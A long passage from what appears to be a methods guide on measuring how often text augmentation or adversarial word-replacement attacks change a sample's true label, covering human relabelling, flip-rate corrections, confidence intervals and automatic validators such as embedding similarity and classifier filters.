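Annotators need to answer the original question at least as well as the people who first labelled the data. For a chest X-ray, that means radiologists. Ordinary readers can judge a short review, and they don't all need to be native speakers. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people with limited English gave the recorded label to 72.4% of altered texts, those with professional English to 72.6%, and native or bilingual speakers to 70.7%.

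The annotators should also be independent of whoever made the variants. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to fool a classifier by replacing words in film reviews while preserving the meaning. Other people judged that only 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier had kept their sentiment. The workers may have misjudged their own edits or knowingly changed the meaning to fool the classifier. Either way, their own reports that the meaning was intact would have been unreliable.

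Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but some now use language models to answer, in which case researchers unknowingly collect a model's answers instead of a person's. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 participants in total and found that the proportion of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as disabling copy and paste reduced model use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

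Researchers often don't notice when crowd workers use a model to answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) covers the experiences of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 of whom reported seeing answers written by a model. Their most common clue was the writing style, which doesn't help in a relabelling study because people only click on a label.

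Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer, which researchers use to exclude people who aren't reading. Some also screen out AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper that used Prolific, cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a check involving a video, while AI agents passed in 17% of attempts. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited about half their participants through Prolific and accepted only those who passed two attention checks.

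Researchers can hide check items among the real ones in a relabelling study. Stepanova and colleagues gave native speakers 100 pairs of sentences and asked whether each pair had the same meaning. Eighty were paraphrases that had passed an automatic filter, and ten were deliberate mismatches that paired a stereotype with a paraphrase of a different stereotype. The annotators rejected every mismatch and accepted between 91.2% and 97.5% of the paraphrases, depending on the language.

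The other ten pairs were paraphrases that the filter had rejected. Annotators rejected none of these in Chinese, two out of ten in Spanish and Russian, and three in English. Stepanova and colleagues conclude that their filter was probably stricter than necessary. They may be right, but the annotators may instead have been lenient. The planted mismatches can't rule this out because they were easy to spot, such as a sentence about women talking a lot paired with one about children being cute. To find out whether annotators notice small changes of meaning, researchers need controls with small edits, such as the contrast sets described in the previous section.

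### How many annotators, and what to do when they disagree

Having more people label each variant reduces mistakes. If annotators are independently wrong 10% of the time, one annotator will mislabel about 10% of variants, a majority vote of three about 2.8%, and a majority vote of five about 0.9%. Adding annotators helps less when a variant is confusing, because people tend to make the same mistake.

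The number of people who should label each variant depends on the purpose. Researchers need several labels per variant to decide which variants to keep, but if they only want to estimate an average rate, they can learn more from one label on each of 500 variants than from five on each of 100. Dyrmishi and colleagues collected 1,656 labels for altered texts from their pool of 3,168, so most texts had one label or none. That is enough to estimate an average, but not to tell flips from ambiguous variants or simple mistakes.

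With five annotators, a reasonable rule is to require four to agree, which meets the 70% threshold that Tramèr and colleagues used for images. If four choose the inherited label, the label is preserved. If four choose the same different label, the variant is a flip, and if four choose "none of these" or "cannot tell", it is invalid. Any other variant is ambiguous, and researchers should report it separately instead of dropping it.

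Some teams discuss difficult cases until they agree. Cegin and colleagues checked the variants themselves and could tick a box marked "borderline case" and return to the text together. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding of the labels, but it can also lead people to agree on one answer for a text that is really ambiguous. Keeping everyone's first answers preserves a record of the original disagreement.

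### How readers labelled the nine attacks' texts

Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the recorded label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The difference is far too large to be chance. But readers also disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks did not cause all of the 28% disagreement on the altered texts.

The table shows the results for each attack. The last column comes from a separate part of the questionnaire, where people saw the original and altered texts together and rated how well the altered text preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

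| Attack | Readers gave the recorded label | Number of labels | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 88 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 205 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 192 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 101 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 226 | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 194 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 222 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 233 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 195 | 1.7 |

PWWS, BERTAttack, PSO, BAE and CLARE differed significantly from the originals. The other four did not, but that doesn't prove they are safe. IGA's figure is based on only 88 labels, so its true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

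BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack choose replacements with a language model that predicts which words fit a gap. This may explain their low scores, because a word that fits can have the opposite meaning to the original, as when "terrible" replaces "delicious" in "The food was delicious".

With only two possible answers, readers who guessed would choose the recorded label about half the time, so 55.4% agreement could mean that BAE and CLARE reversed the sentiment of many texts or made many impossible to judge. A "cannot tell" option would have shown which had happened. Readers rated the clarity of CLARE's texts at 2.88 out of 4, higher than for any other attack except FGA, though below the 3.44 they gave the originals. If most of CLARE's texts had been gibberish, the rating should have been lower, so real changes of sentiment probably account for much of the result.

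The share of words replaced had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the recorded label, although texts with more replacements were less clear and looked more suspicious. One word can reverse the meaning of a short review. Limiting replacements therefore does not reliably protect a label, even though it makes the text look more natural.

### Why studies report such different rates

Asthana and colleagues found that attacks preserved 67.6% of labels, while Cegin and colleagues found rates of 95% to 100% for augmentation. The gap comes partly from the changes themselves, since Cegin and colleagues weren't trying to fool a classifier. The two teams also asked people different questions and scored the answers differently.

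In 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, Asthana and colleagues showed each of 5,581 altered texts to five workers on Mechanical Turk. For sentiment, workers rated each text from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strongly positive, and the researchers took the median rating. In two-class tasks, they counted a positive label as preserved if the median was above 3, and a negative label as preserved if it was below 3. A median of exactly 3 counted as a failure.

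Mozes and colleagues also used a five-point scale, but took the mean of about three or four ratings per text and left out the 80 texts whose mean was exactly 3. Suppose five people rate an altered positive review 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Asthana and colleagues would count the label as lost because the median is 3, while Mozes and colleagues would count it as preserved because the mean is 3.4. If the form had offered only "positive" and "negative", the result would depend on what the two people who rated it 3 chose instead.

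This could be one reason two studies of the same kind of text disagree so much. Both altered film reviews from IMDB and looked at the altered versions that fooled a classifier. Asthana and colleagues found a preservation rate of 52.4%, while Mozes and colleagues found rates between 82% and 93% for the four automatic attacks they tested. The studies also used different sets of attacks and different crowd-working platforms, so scoring can't explain the whole difference.

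Text length can matter too. TextFooler kept the label in 93% of cases in the study by Mozes and colleagues and 85.9% in the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues. For BAE, the figures were 82% and 55.4%. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, whereas IMDB reviews are often much longer. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but readers still gave the review the lowest possible rating, presumably because the rest of it was so negative.

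How often labels survive depends on the task, even when the scoring stays the same. Asthana and colleagues found that 48% to 52% of labels survived in their three sentiment datasets, compared with about 81% in each of the three abuse datasets. Replacing an adjective can turn a bad review into a good one, but it usually leaves an abusive comment abusive.

Cegin and colleagues looked at the source, its label and the variant together, then decided whether the variant both kept the source's meaning and fitted the label. Because a variant had to pass both tests, the pass rate can't be higher than it would be for the label alone. For example, changing "Show me flights to Boston" to "Show me flights to Denver" changes the meaning, but the label "flight request" is still correct. Variants made by programs that inserted or swapped words passed 95% to 97% of the time, and their main problem was mistakes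 with names. Back-translations passed 98% to 99% of the time, and paraphrases by the language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 always passed.

The rates were high despite this stricter question, probably because the changes were mild. The researchers were also checking their own data and could see the expected label, which may have raised the rates. Another drawback of a single combined answer is that readers can't tell whether a rejected variant had a false label or only a different meaning. Asking about the label first, and then separately about the meaning, solves this.

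People's judgments of a variant's label and of whether it preserves the original meaning can differ widely. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the recorded label to 86.8% of texts altered by the Kuleshov attack, but people who compared the altered texts with the originals rated the preservation of meaning at 2.09 out of 4, where 2 stood for "somehow".

### Saving time by grouping variants

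Checking every variant by hand would remove much of the benefit of augmentation. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) introduces INSPECTOR, a tool that reduces the work by grouping variants by the change that made them. Changes of the same type often fail in the same way. Deleting words, for instance, can turn "ends up being surprisingly dull" into "up being surprising", which no longer fits the label "negative".

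The user reads a few variants and marks whether their labels are correct. INSPECTOR then shows how many of the inspected variants produced by the same change were good, for example 11 of 14. If the user trusts the change, they can accept every variant in the group with one click. They can also sort variants by fluency or grammar and see the label GPT-3.5 would give each one.

Kang and colleagues tested INSPECTOR on 15 computer science students, who had up to 20 minutes for each task. With the tool, they identified an average of 277 film reviews with correct labels, compared with 82 using a version without the grouping and other aids. For tweets that might contain hate speech, the averages were 259 and 63. Accuracy hardly changed, from 88% to 85.3% for reviews and from 89.1% to 90% for tweets. The students rated grouping by type of change as the most useful feature. They found little use for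 grouping by features of the source text, such as whether it mentioned a place.

Accepting a whole group means accepting its bad variants too. If 3 of the 14 variants inspected were wrong, about a fifth of the rest may also be wrong. Finding no errors in 14 variants is still limited evidence, since a group with 19% false labels has about a 5% chance of producing that result.

INSPECTOR also displays the inherited label and the model's prediction, so its users aren't relabelling blind. One student refused to use the groups "in order to give an unbiased opinion". The tool is therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset than to measuring its flip rate. But the grouping works just as well with hidden labels. Annotators can first relabel a small random sample from each type of change, then spend the rest of their time on the types that produced errors.

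## Calculating how often the label changed

Relabelling produces a mismatch rate, the share of answers that differ from the inherited label. To turn this into a flip rate, researchers have to correct for the baseline, the rate at which people disagree with the labels of unaltered examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a mismatch rate of 28.14% on altered reviews and a baseline of 11.22%. If each review has a clear sentiment and readers make mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, the attacks reversed about 22% of the labels.

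### From mismatch to flip rate

Let m be the mismatch on variants, e the baseline disagreement and f the flip rate. With two possible labels, a mismatch can arise in two ways. Either the label flipped and the reader answered correctly, which has probability f(1 − e), or the label survived and the reader got it wrong, which has probability (1 − f)e. Adding these gives

m = f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e = e + f(1 − 2e)

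and therefore

f = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) proves the same relationship. For the altered reviews, f = (0.2814 − 0.1122) / (1 − 0.2244) = 0.1692 / 0.7756, or about 0.22.

Subtracting e from m gives 0.17, which is too low because some flips go uncounted. When a review's correct label has flipped and the reader misjudges the review, the reader's wrong answer matches the inherited label.

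With more than two classes, a mistaken reader is less likely to hit the inherited label by accident. If there are K classes and mistakes fall evenly among the wrong ones, the formula becomes

f = (m − e) / (1 − eK / (K − 1))

With ten classes, the same m and e would give about 0.19.

Baseline disagreement includes errors in the original labels as well as readers' mistakes. The formula still works if those errors are unrelated to the flips, but f then measures only how often the change reversed the correct answer. For example, if 5% of the source labels were already wrong and a change reversed 22% of the correct answers, about 25% of the variants would have wrong labels.

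### When guessing looks like flipping

The correction assumes that readers misjudge altered reviews as often as originals. Awkward wording could easily make the altered reviews harder to judge. If readers misjudged 20% of them instead of 11%, the flip rate would fall from 22% to about 14%.

It also assumes that mistakes are unrelated to flips. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower limits for a classifier's true error rate when its errors may be related to those of the person who labelled its test data. Similar reasoning shows that f must lie between m − e and m + e, however mistakes and flips are related. For the altered reviews, this range is 17% to 39%, so subtraction gives the lowest possible value. These limits still assume that readers make mistakes at the baseline rate.

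Garbled text causes a worse problem, because readers without a "cannot tell" option have to guess. If a share g of the variants is unreadable and half the guesses differ from the inherited label, the algebra gives

f + g/2 = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

The mismatch in the altered reviews therefore fits a flip rate of 22% with no unreadable text as well as it fits no flips with 44% unreadable text. Collecting more answers can't settle which is right, because both would produce the same mismatch.

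Applied to each attack separately, the formula gives about 2% for IGA and 43% for BAE and CLARE, but those figures also include half of any unreadable text. If the form has a "cannot tell" option, researchers can avoid this by calculating m from the readable variants alone.

### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

A rate from a sample needs a confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated studies. The simplest formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. When Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated samples of 100, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

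[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of variants and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Can vectors read minds better than experts?*, had experts relabel 165 variants from each of seven ways of altering children's test answers. One method preserved 94% of labels (Wilson interval roughly 89% to 97%), and another preserved 68% (roughly 60% to 75%). The intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second method's flip rate was only about 15%, however, because another 17% of its variants were too incoherent to score.

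If a study finds no flips, the simplest formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the researchers had proved that flips never happen. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals partly for this reason. Another way to get an upper limit is to find the flip rate at which a sample with no flips becomes implausible. With a true rate of f, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 variants is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 1%. In general, zero flips in n variants gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 variants with no flips.

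This bound only makes sense if the labels are reliable. Single readers who disagreed with 11% of the original labels would produce about 34 mismatches in 300 variants even if augmentation had changed none of the true labels. A panel that relabels each variant several times can remove most of those mistakes.

When researchers use the correction instead, the interval has to reflect uncertainty in both m and e. If they collected n_v answers on variants and n_o on originals, the standard error of f is approximately

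√[m(1 − m)/n_v + (1 − 2f)² e(1 − e)/n_o] / (1 − 2e)

and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either way. Dyrmishi and colleagues collected 1,656 answers on altered texts. If they had about as many on originals, the 22% estimate has an interval of about 19% to 25%. That is slightly too narrow, because it treats several answers from one person as independent. It also covers only sampling error, so it doesn't include the much larger uncertainty about unreadable text.

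To plan a study, researchers can turn the simple formula around. Estimating a rate p to within w either way takes about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / w²

variants. For a flip rate of 10%, give or take three percentage points, that is 384 variants with error-free labels. With single readers who disagree with 11% of originals, it rises to about 1,090, plus enough originals to measure the baseline accurately.

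### Several variants of one source

These formulas treat every variant as a separate piece of evidence. Ten paraphrases of one review are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because a sarcastic review might lose its sarcasm in all of them while a plain one survives every time. If r is the correlation between outcomes for variants of the same source, and each source has k variants, the variance of the estimated rate is larger by a factor called the design effect:

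design effect = 1 + r(k − 1)

*GYROval* (2026) applies the formula to language-model tests and traces it to survey sampling. If a study includes ten variants of each of 30 sources and r is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 variants give about as much information as 55 unrelated ones. If no labels flipped, the upper bound on the flip rate would be roughly 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 unrelated variants would give.

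*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten language versions. The standard error was 0.86 percentage points when all 2,500 items were treated as independent, and 1.62 points when the versions of each question were treated as a group. The 2,500 items therefore gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

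One way to allow for the groups is a cluster bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of sources, with replacement, and keeps all the variants of each source. It recalculates the rate for each sample, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studies how language models play strategic games, a cluster bootstrap made intervals a median of 4.1 times wider.

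Such methods need enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals adjusted for groups were too narrow in small samples. The simplest solution is to relabel only one randomly chosen variant per source, since 300 variants from 300 sources provide more information than ten from each of 30 sources.

### Separate rates for each class and strength

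If a change flips 40% of the labels in a class that makes up a tenth of the dataset and 1% of the labels in the other classes, the overall flip rate is only 4.9%. Researchers therefore need a flip rate for each class. They should also calculate the baseline disagreement for each class, since readers may find some classes harder than others.

Estimating separate flip rates requires many more labels. Kovatchev and colleagues sampled five variants for each combination of test question and label. Even if all five kept their label, the Wilson interval for the share that do would run from 57% to 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues had between 7 and 76 answers for each attack at each strength it reached, which is also too few for most of these comparisons. Ruling out a flip rate above 5% takes about 60 variants with no flips, so doing this for every combination of ten classes and four strengths would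 take about 2,400 variants.

As a formula, the reweighting described earlier is

f = Σ π_j f_j, with standard error √[Σ π_j² f_j(1 − f_j)/n_j]

where π_j is the share of all variants in group j, and n_j is the number of them that people labelled.

Sampling equally from every group helps compare groups but can make the overall estimate less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated checking 200 of a language model's answers, grouped by how confident the model was. The typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they sampled equally from each group, but 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. The groups differed greatly in size, as classes and augmentation strengths often do in augmented data.

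### Discarding the variants that people disagree on

Dropping variants on which annotators disagree can badly distort the result. Suppose that out of 100 variants, 76 clearly keep their label, 4 clearly flip and 20 are ambiguous, with people equally likely to choose either label. Two annotators will disagree on about 10 of the ambiguous variants. If the researchers drop those 10, they are left with 81 variants that seem to keep their label and 9 that seem to flip. They will report that 90% of labels survived and 10% flipped, when the true figures are 76% and 4%, and they will report none of the 20 ambiguous variants as ambiguous.

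More annotators won't necessarily resolve such cases. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted even as researchers collected more ratings. Higher agreement after filtering also doesn't show that the labels are better. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests automatic evaluators of AI agents, filtering raised agreement by removing pairs on which annotators had split, not pairs they found difficult.

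If a published study has dropped some variants, readers can calculate the range of possible results by assuming first that none of them kept their label and then that all of them did. In the house number experiment by Riccio and Tonella, about six images still showed a 5 and the assessors disagreed on 26, so the share of all 100 that still showed a 5 could be from 6% to 32%.

Leaving out a few items has little effect on the overall rate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, dropped 8 of 251 human-labelled items because the situation was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible. Including those eight could change an overall rate by only about three percentage points.

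### Correcting an automatic validator with a few human labels

An automatic validator, which is a program or model that accepts or rejects variants in place of a person, can check a whole dataset cheaply. The share it rejects isn't the flip rate, however, because it will miss some flips and reject some good variants. Its sensitivity is the share of real flips that it rejects, and its specificity is the share of preserved labels that it accepts. If q is the share of all variants it rejects, then

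q = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presented it as a way to estimate how common a disease is from a medical test that sometimes gives the wrong result. The earlier correction for human readers is the special case in which sensitivity and specificity both equal 1 − e.

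Suppose a validator rejects 12% of variants and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate of label changes is f = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65, or about 0.11. In a set of 1,000 variants, the label changed in about 108. The validator caught about 75 of these, missed about 32 and wrongly rejected about 45 good variants. The uncorrected 12% is close to the corrected rate only because the misses and wrong rejections nearly cancel. If the same validator had rejected 6% of variants, the corrected rate would be about 1.5%.

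To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a small calibration set that the validator also checks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language models that grade answers. They calculate its uncertainty from the size of both samples. If the validator checks N variants and the calibration set contains n₁ flips and n₀ preserved labels, the standard error is approximately

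√[q(1 − q)/N + f² × sens(1 − sens)/n₁ + (1 − f)² × spec(1 − spec)/n₀] / (sens + spec − 1)

Checking more variants automatically reduces only the first term, so the other two set a limit on precision.

Another approach is prediction-powered inference, which measures the validator's average error and subtracts it. Suppose people label 200 random variants and find 22 flips, while the validator rejects 26 of the same 200. It overestimates the rate by two percentage points, so if it rejects 12% of the whole dataset, the corrected rate is 10%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human result and gives the validator more or less weight depending on how informative it is:

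f = h + w(q − q_h)

Here h is the flip rate people found in the small sample, q_h is the share of that sample the validator rejected, and w is the weight.

The table compares the methods for the validator above, which has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. It assumes that people label 200 random variants without error and that the validator checks another 10,000.

| Method | 95% margin around a flip rate of 11% |
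|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.4 points |

With this validator, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate that ignores the validator. A validator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 would reverse this by reducing the Rogan–Gladen margin to ±1.9 points. Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge one another's answers to a multiple-choice test, and only 6 of the 56 pairings had a judge accurate enough for this estimator to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), adding model judgements to human ones improved precision only slightly.

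Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a model only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and says a model below 0.2 is too poor to use. The validator in the table has a squared correlation of 0.38. Arawjo's software doesn't calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels. The correction is still needed when agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was often greatest when agreement was almost perfect.

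The choice of method also depends on where the calibration examples came from. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the variants under study. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use a calibration set with a different proportion of flips, as Lee and colleagues show, so researchers can add deliberately flipped controls such as contrast sets. But the validator must detect the controls and the real flips at the same rate. If the controls are more obvious, its measured sensitivity will be too high and the estimated flip rate too low.

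Leaving ambiguous examples out of the calibration set can cause the same error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests an automatic search for mislabelled photographs. The search found 39% of the wrong labels on images that at least 90% of people classified correctly, but 11% to 18% on the other images. In the worked example, if the validator's true sensitivity were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the flip rate would be 16%, not 11%.

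Researchers also need to calibrate the validator separately for each kind of change. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so when this value is small, a slight error in either figure has a large effect on the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this value was 0.38 for one model when it graded one system's biology answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. Using the same calibration for both systems could make the worse one look better. Similarly, a validator might have a specificity of 0.95 on back-translations but only 0.90 on texts with deleted words. If it rejected 12% of the texts with deleted words, the calibration from back-translations would give a flip rate of 11% instead of the correct 3%.

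*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. On 164 calibration pairs with human labels, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling whole papers and allowing for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. None of the calibration pairs compared two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for pairs that did.

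A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 can mean that such an assumption is wrong. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. A slightly negative rate can also occur by chance when flips are rare. But if the validator above rejected only 2% of 10,000 variants, the estimate would be −5%. Chance variation among those variants couldn't explain that, because a validator with a specificity of 0.95 should reject about 5% even if no labels had flipped. The researchers would need to label more of the actual variants by hand and measure the validator's specificity again.

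## Checking labels automatically

People can relabel a few hundred variants, but an automatic validator can check every variant in a dataset. However, the common validators measure properties related to label preservation rather than label preservation itself, and they miss false labels for different reasons.

| Validator | What it measures | False labels it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | How close the source and the variant are in a model's internal representation | Small edits that reverse the answer, such as a deleted "not" |
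| Classifier trained on the original data | Whether the classifier predicts the inherited label | Flips that the classifier doesn't notice |
| Entailment model | Whether the source and the variant follow from each other | Changes to labels about style, and some changes of number or strength |
| Language-model judge | Whether a language model, given written criteria, finds the meaning or label unchanged | Errors that the judge shares with the program that made the variant |
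| Reconstruction-error detector | Whether the variant resembles the training data | Any flip that looks natural |

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model calculates to represent a text or image. A similarity check calculates one embedding, u, for the source and another, v, for the variant. It then finds the cosine of the angle between them,

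cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and accepts the variant if the result is above a threshold. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

Filtering by embedding similarity can fail to catch a changed label. Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings had only three numbers, for topic, sentiment and choice of words. "The food was good" might be (4, 1, 2). "The food was not good" has the same topic and nearly the same words but the opposite sentiment, so it might be (4, −1, 2). "I enjoyed my meal" has the same topic and sentiment but different words, so it might be (4, 1, −2). The original sentence's cosine similarity to the negation is (16 − 1 + 4)/21, or 0.90, and its similarity to the paraphrase is (16 + 1 − 4)/21, or 0.62. Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase will also accept the negation, which has the opposite label.

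Real embeddings don't have a single number for sentiment, but they behave similarly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. On this one example, eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The models did better on a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, but they still scored the paraphrase higher than the negation in only 77% of cases.

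Similarity scores can be even less sensitive to negation in long texts, because one "not" is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. The negated sentence was more similar to the original (0.98) than a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available" (0.96).

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a similarity check already in use in an AI agent system, where it was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them. The check rejected only rewrites that scored below 0.60, and the lowest score was 0.83. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

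A higher threshold would not have helped much. Even when Frias chose the threshold that worked best on the test examples, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The check did worst on changes of quantity and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and somewhat better on negation.

Similarity scores can rank a reversed instruction above a faithful restatement because they mostly track how many words two texts share. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by changing most of the words. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%.

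When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same overlap, the two best embedding models did much better, scoring the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The embeddings therefore contain some information about negation, but differences in wording usually obscure it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that embed images and captions together. Adding "not" to a caption moves its embedding in a consistent direction, but the similarity score reflects this poorly. Filters that compare a generated image with its caption may therefore accept a picture of something the caption says is absent.

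These results come from small sets of examples, and Frias's had a single annotator. They still show that a high similarity score isn't evidence of an unchanged label unless someone has tested the similarity check on small edits that reverse the meaning.

Researchers knew by 2020 that common similarity thresholds were too low. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people how strongly they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), that the changes made by two word-replacement attacks preserved meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack 2.70, although both used similarity thresholds. For example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

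Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler, 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between whole sentences. They also added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Much of the attack's apparent success had depended on changes that people didn't think preserved meaning. The thresholds suited those attacks, which replace words one at a time, but would reject many good paraphrases.

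Morris and colleagues also point out that a change can keep a text's meaning but make its label false. An example is replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English.

### A classifier trained on the original data

Another approach is to train a classifier on the original labelled examples, run it on each variant, and keep the variant only if the prediction matches the inherited label. Unlike a similarity check, this at least tests whether the label still applies. But the classifier can only detect label changes that it has learned to recognise, and the small network that Kaushik and colleagues trained on film reviews would have missed many.

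An early check appears in *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), which introduced a popular set of four text changes: replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping words and deleting words. To test whether these changes preserved labels, Wei and Zou trained a network to distinguish statements of a product's advantages from statements of its disadvantages. They then made nine variants of each test sentence and plotted the network's internal representations of the originals and variants in two dimensions. The variants lay close to their originals, and Wei and Zou took this as a sign that most had kept their labels.

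They did not ask people to relabel any variants. If the network was largely insensitive to the word "not", deleting it would barely move a sentence on the plot. The plot therefore shows that the network responded similarly to the variants and their sources, which would also happen if the correct label had changed and the network had failed to detect it.

The check becomes circular when researchers filter variants with the same model that they want to test. Let M be that model. The filter keeps a variant only if

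M(T(x)) = y

so M will score 100% on the filtered variants, whatever its real ability. Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 variants, of which 900 have true labels and 100 have flipped. M classifies 720 of the 900 correctly, and gives the old label to 40 of the flips. The filter keeps 760 variants. It throws away 180 good ones, which are exactly those that would have revealed M's weaknesses, and keeps 40 false labels, because M makes the same mistake as the augmentation.

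Filtering training data this way has a similar drawback, since the model is trained mostly on variants it can already classify. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much good data such a filter could discard. Zhang trained a model to check whether summaries of scientific sentences reported quantities correctly, then rewrote quantities in correct summaries using equivalent units, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. A conversion table guarantees that these rewrites are still correct, but the model accepted only 66 of 181. It classified 99 of the others as errors of scale, apparently because the numbers looked different.

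Filtering with the model would have discarded 115 good variants and kept the 66 it already handled correctly. Zhang instead trained the model on unfiltered rewrites of this kind, after which it accepted 98%. Zhang could do this because the conversion table provided a check that didn't depend on the model.

If a different model does the filtering, a 100% score is no longer guaranteed, but the two models can share weaknesses. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a much larger language model, accepted 83% of the same unit conversions, so it would still have rejected about one in six good variants.

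### Entailment models

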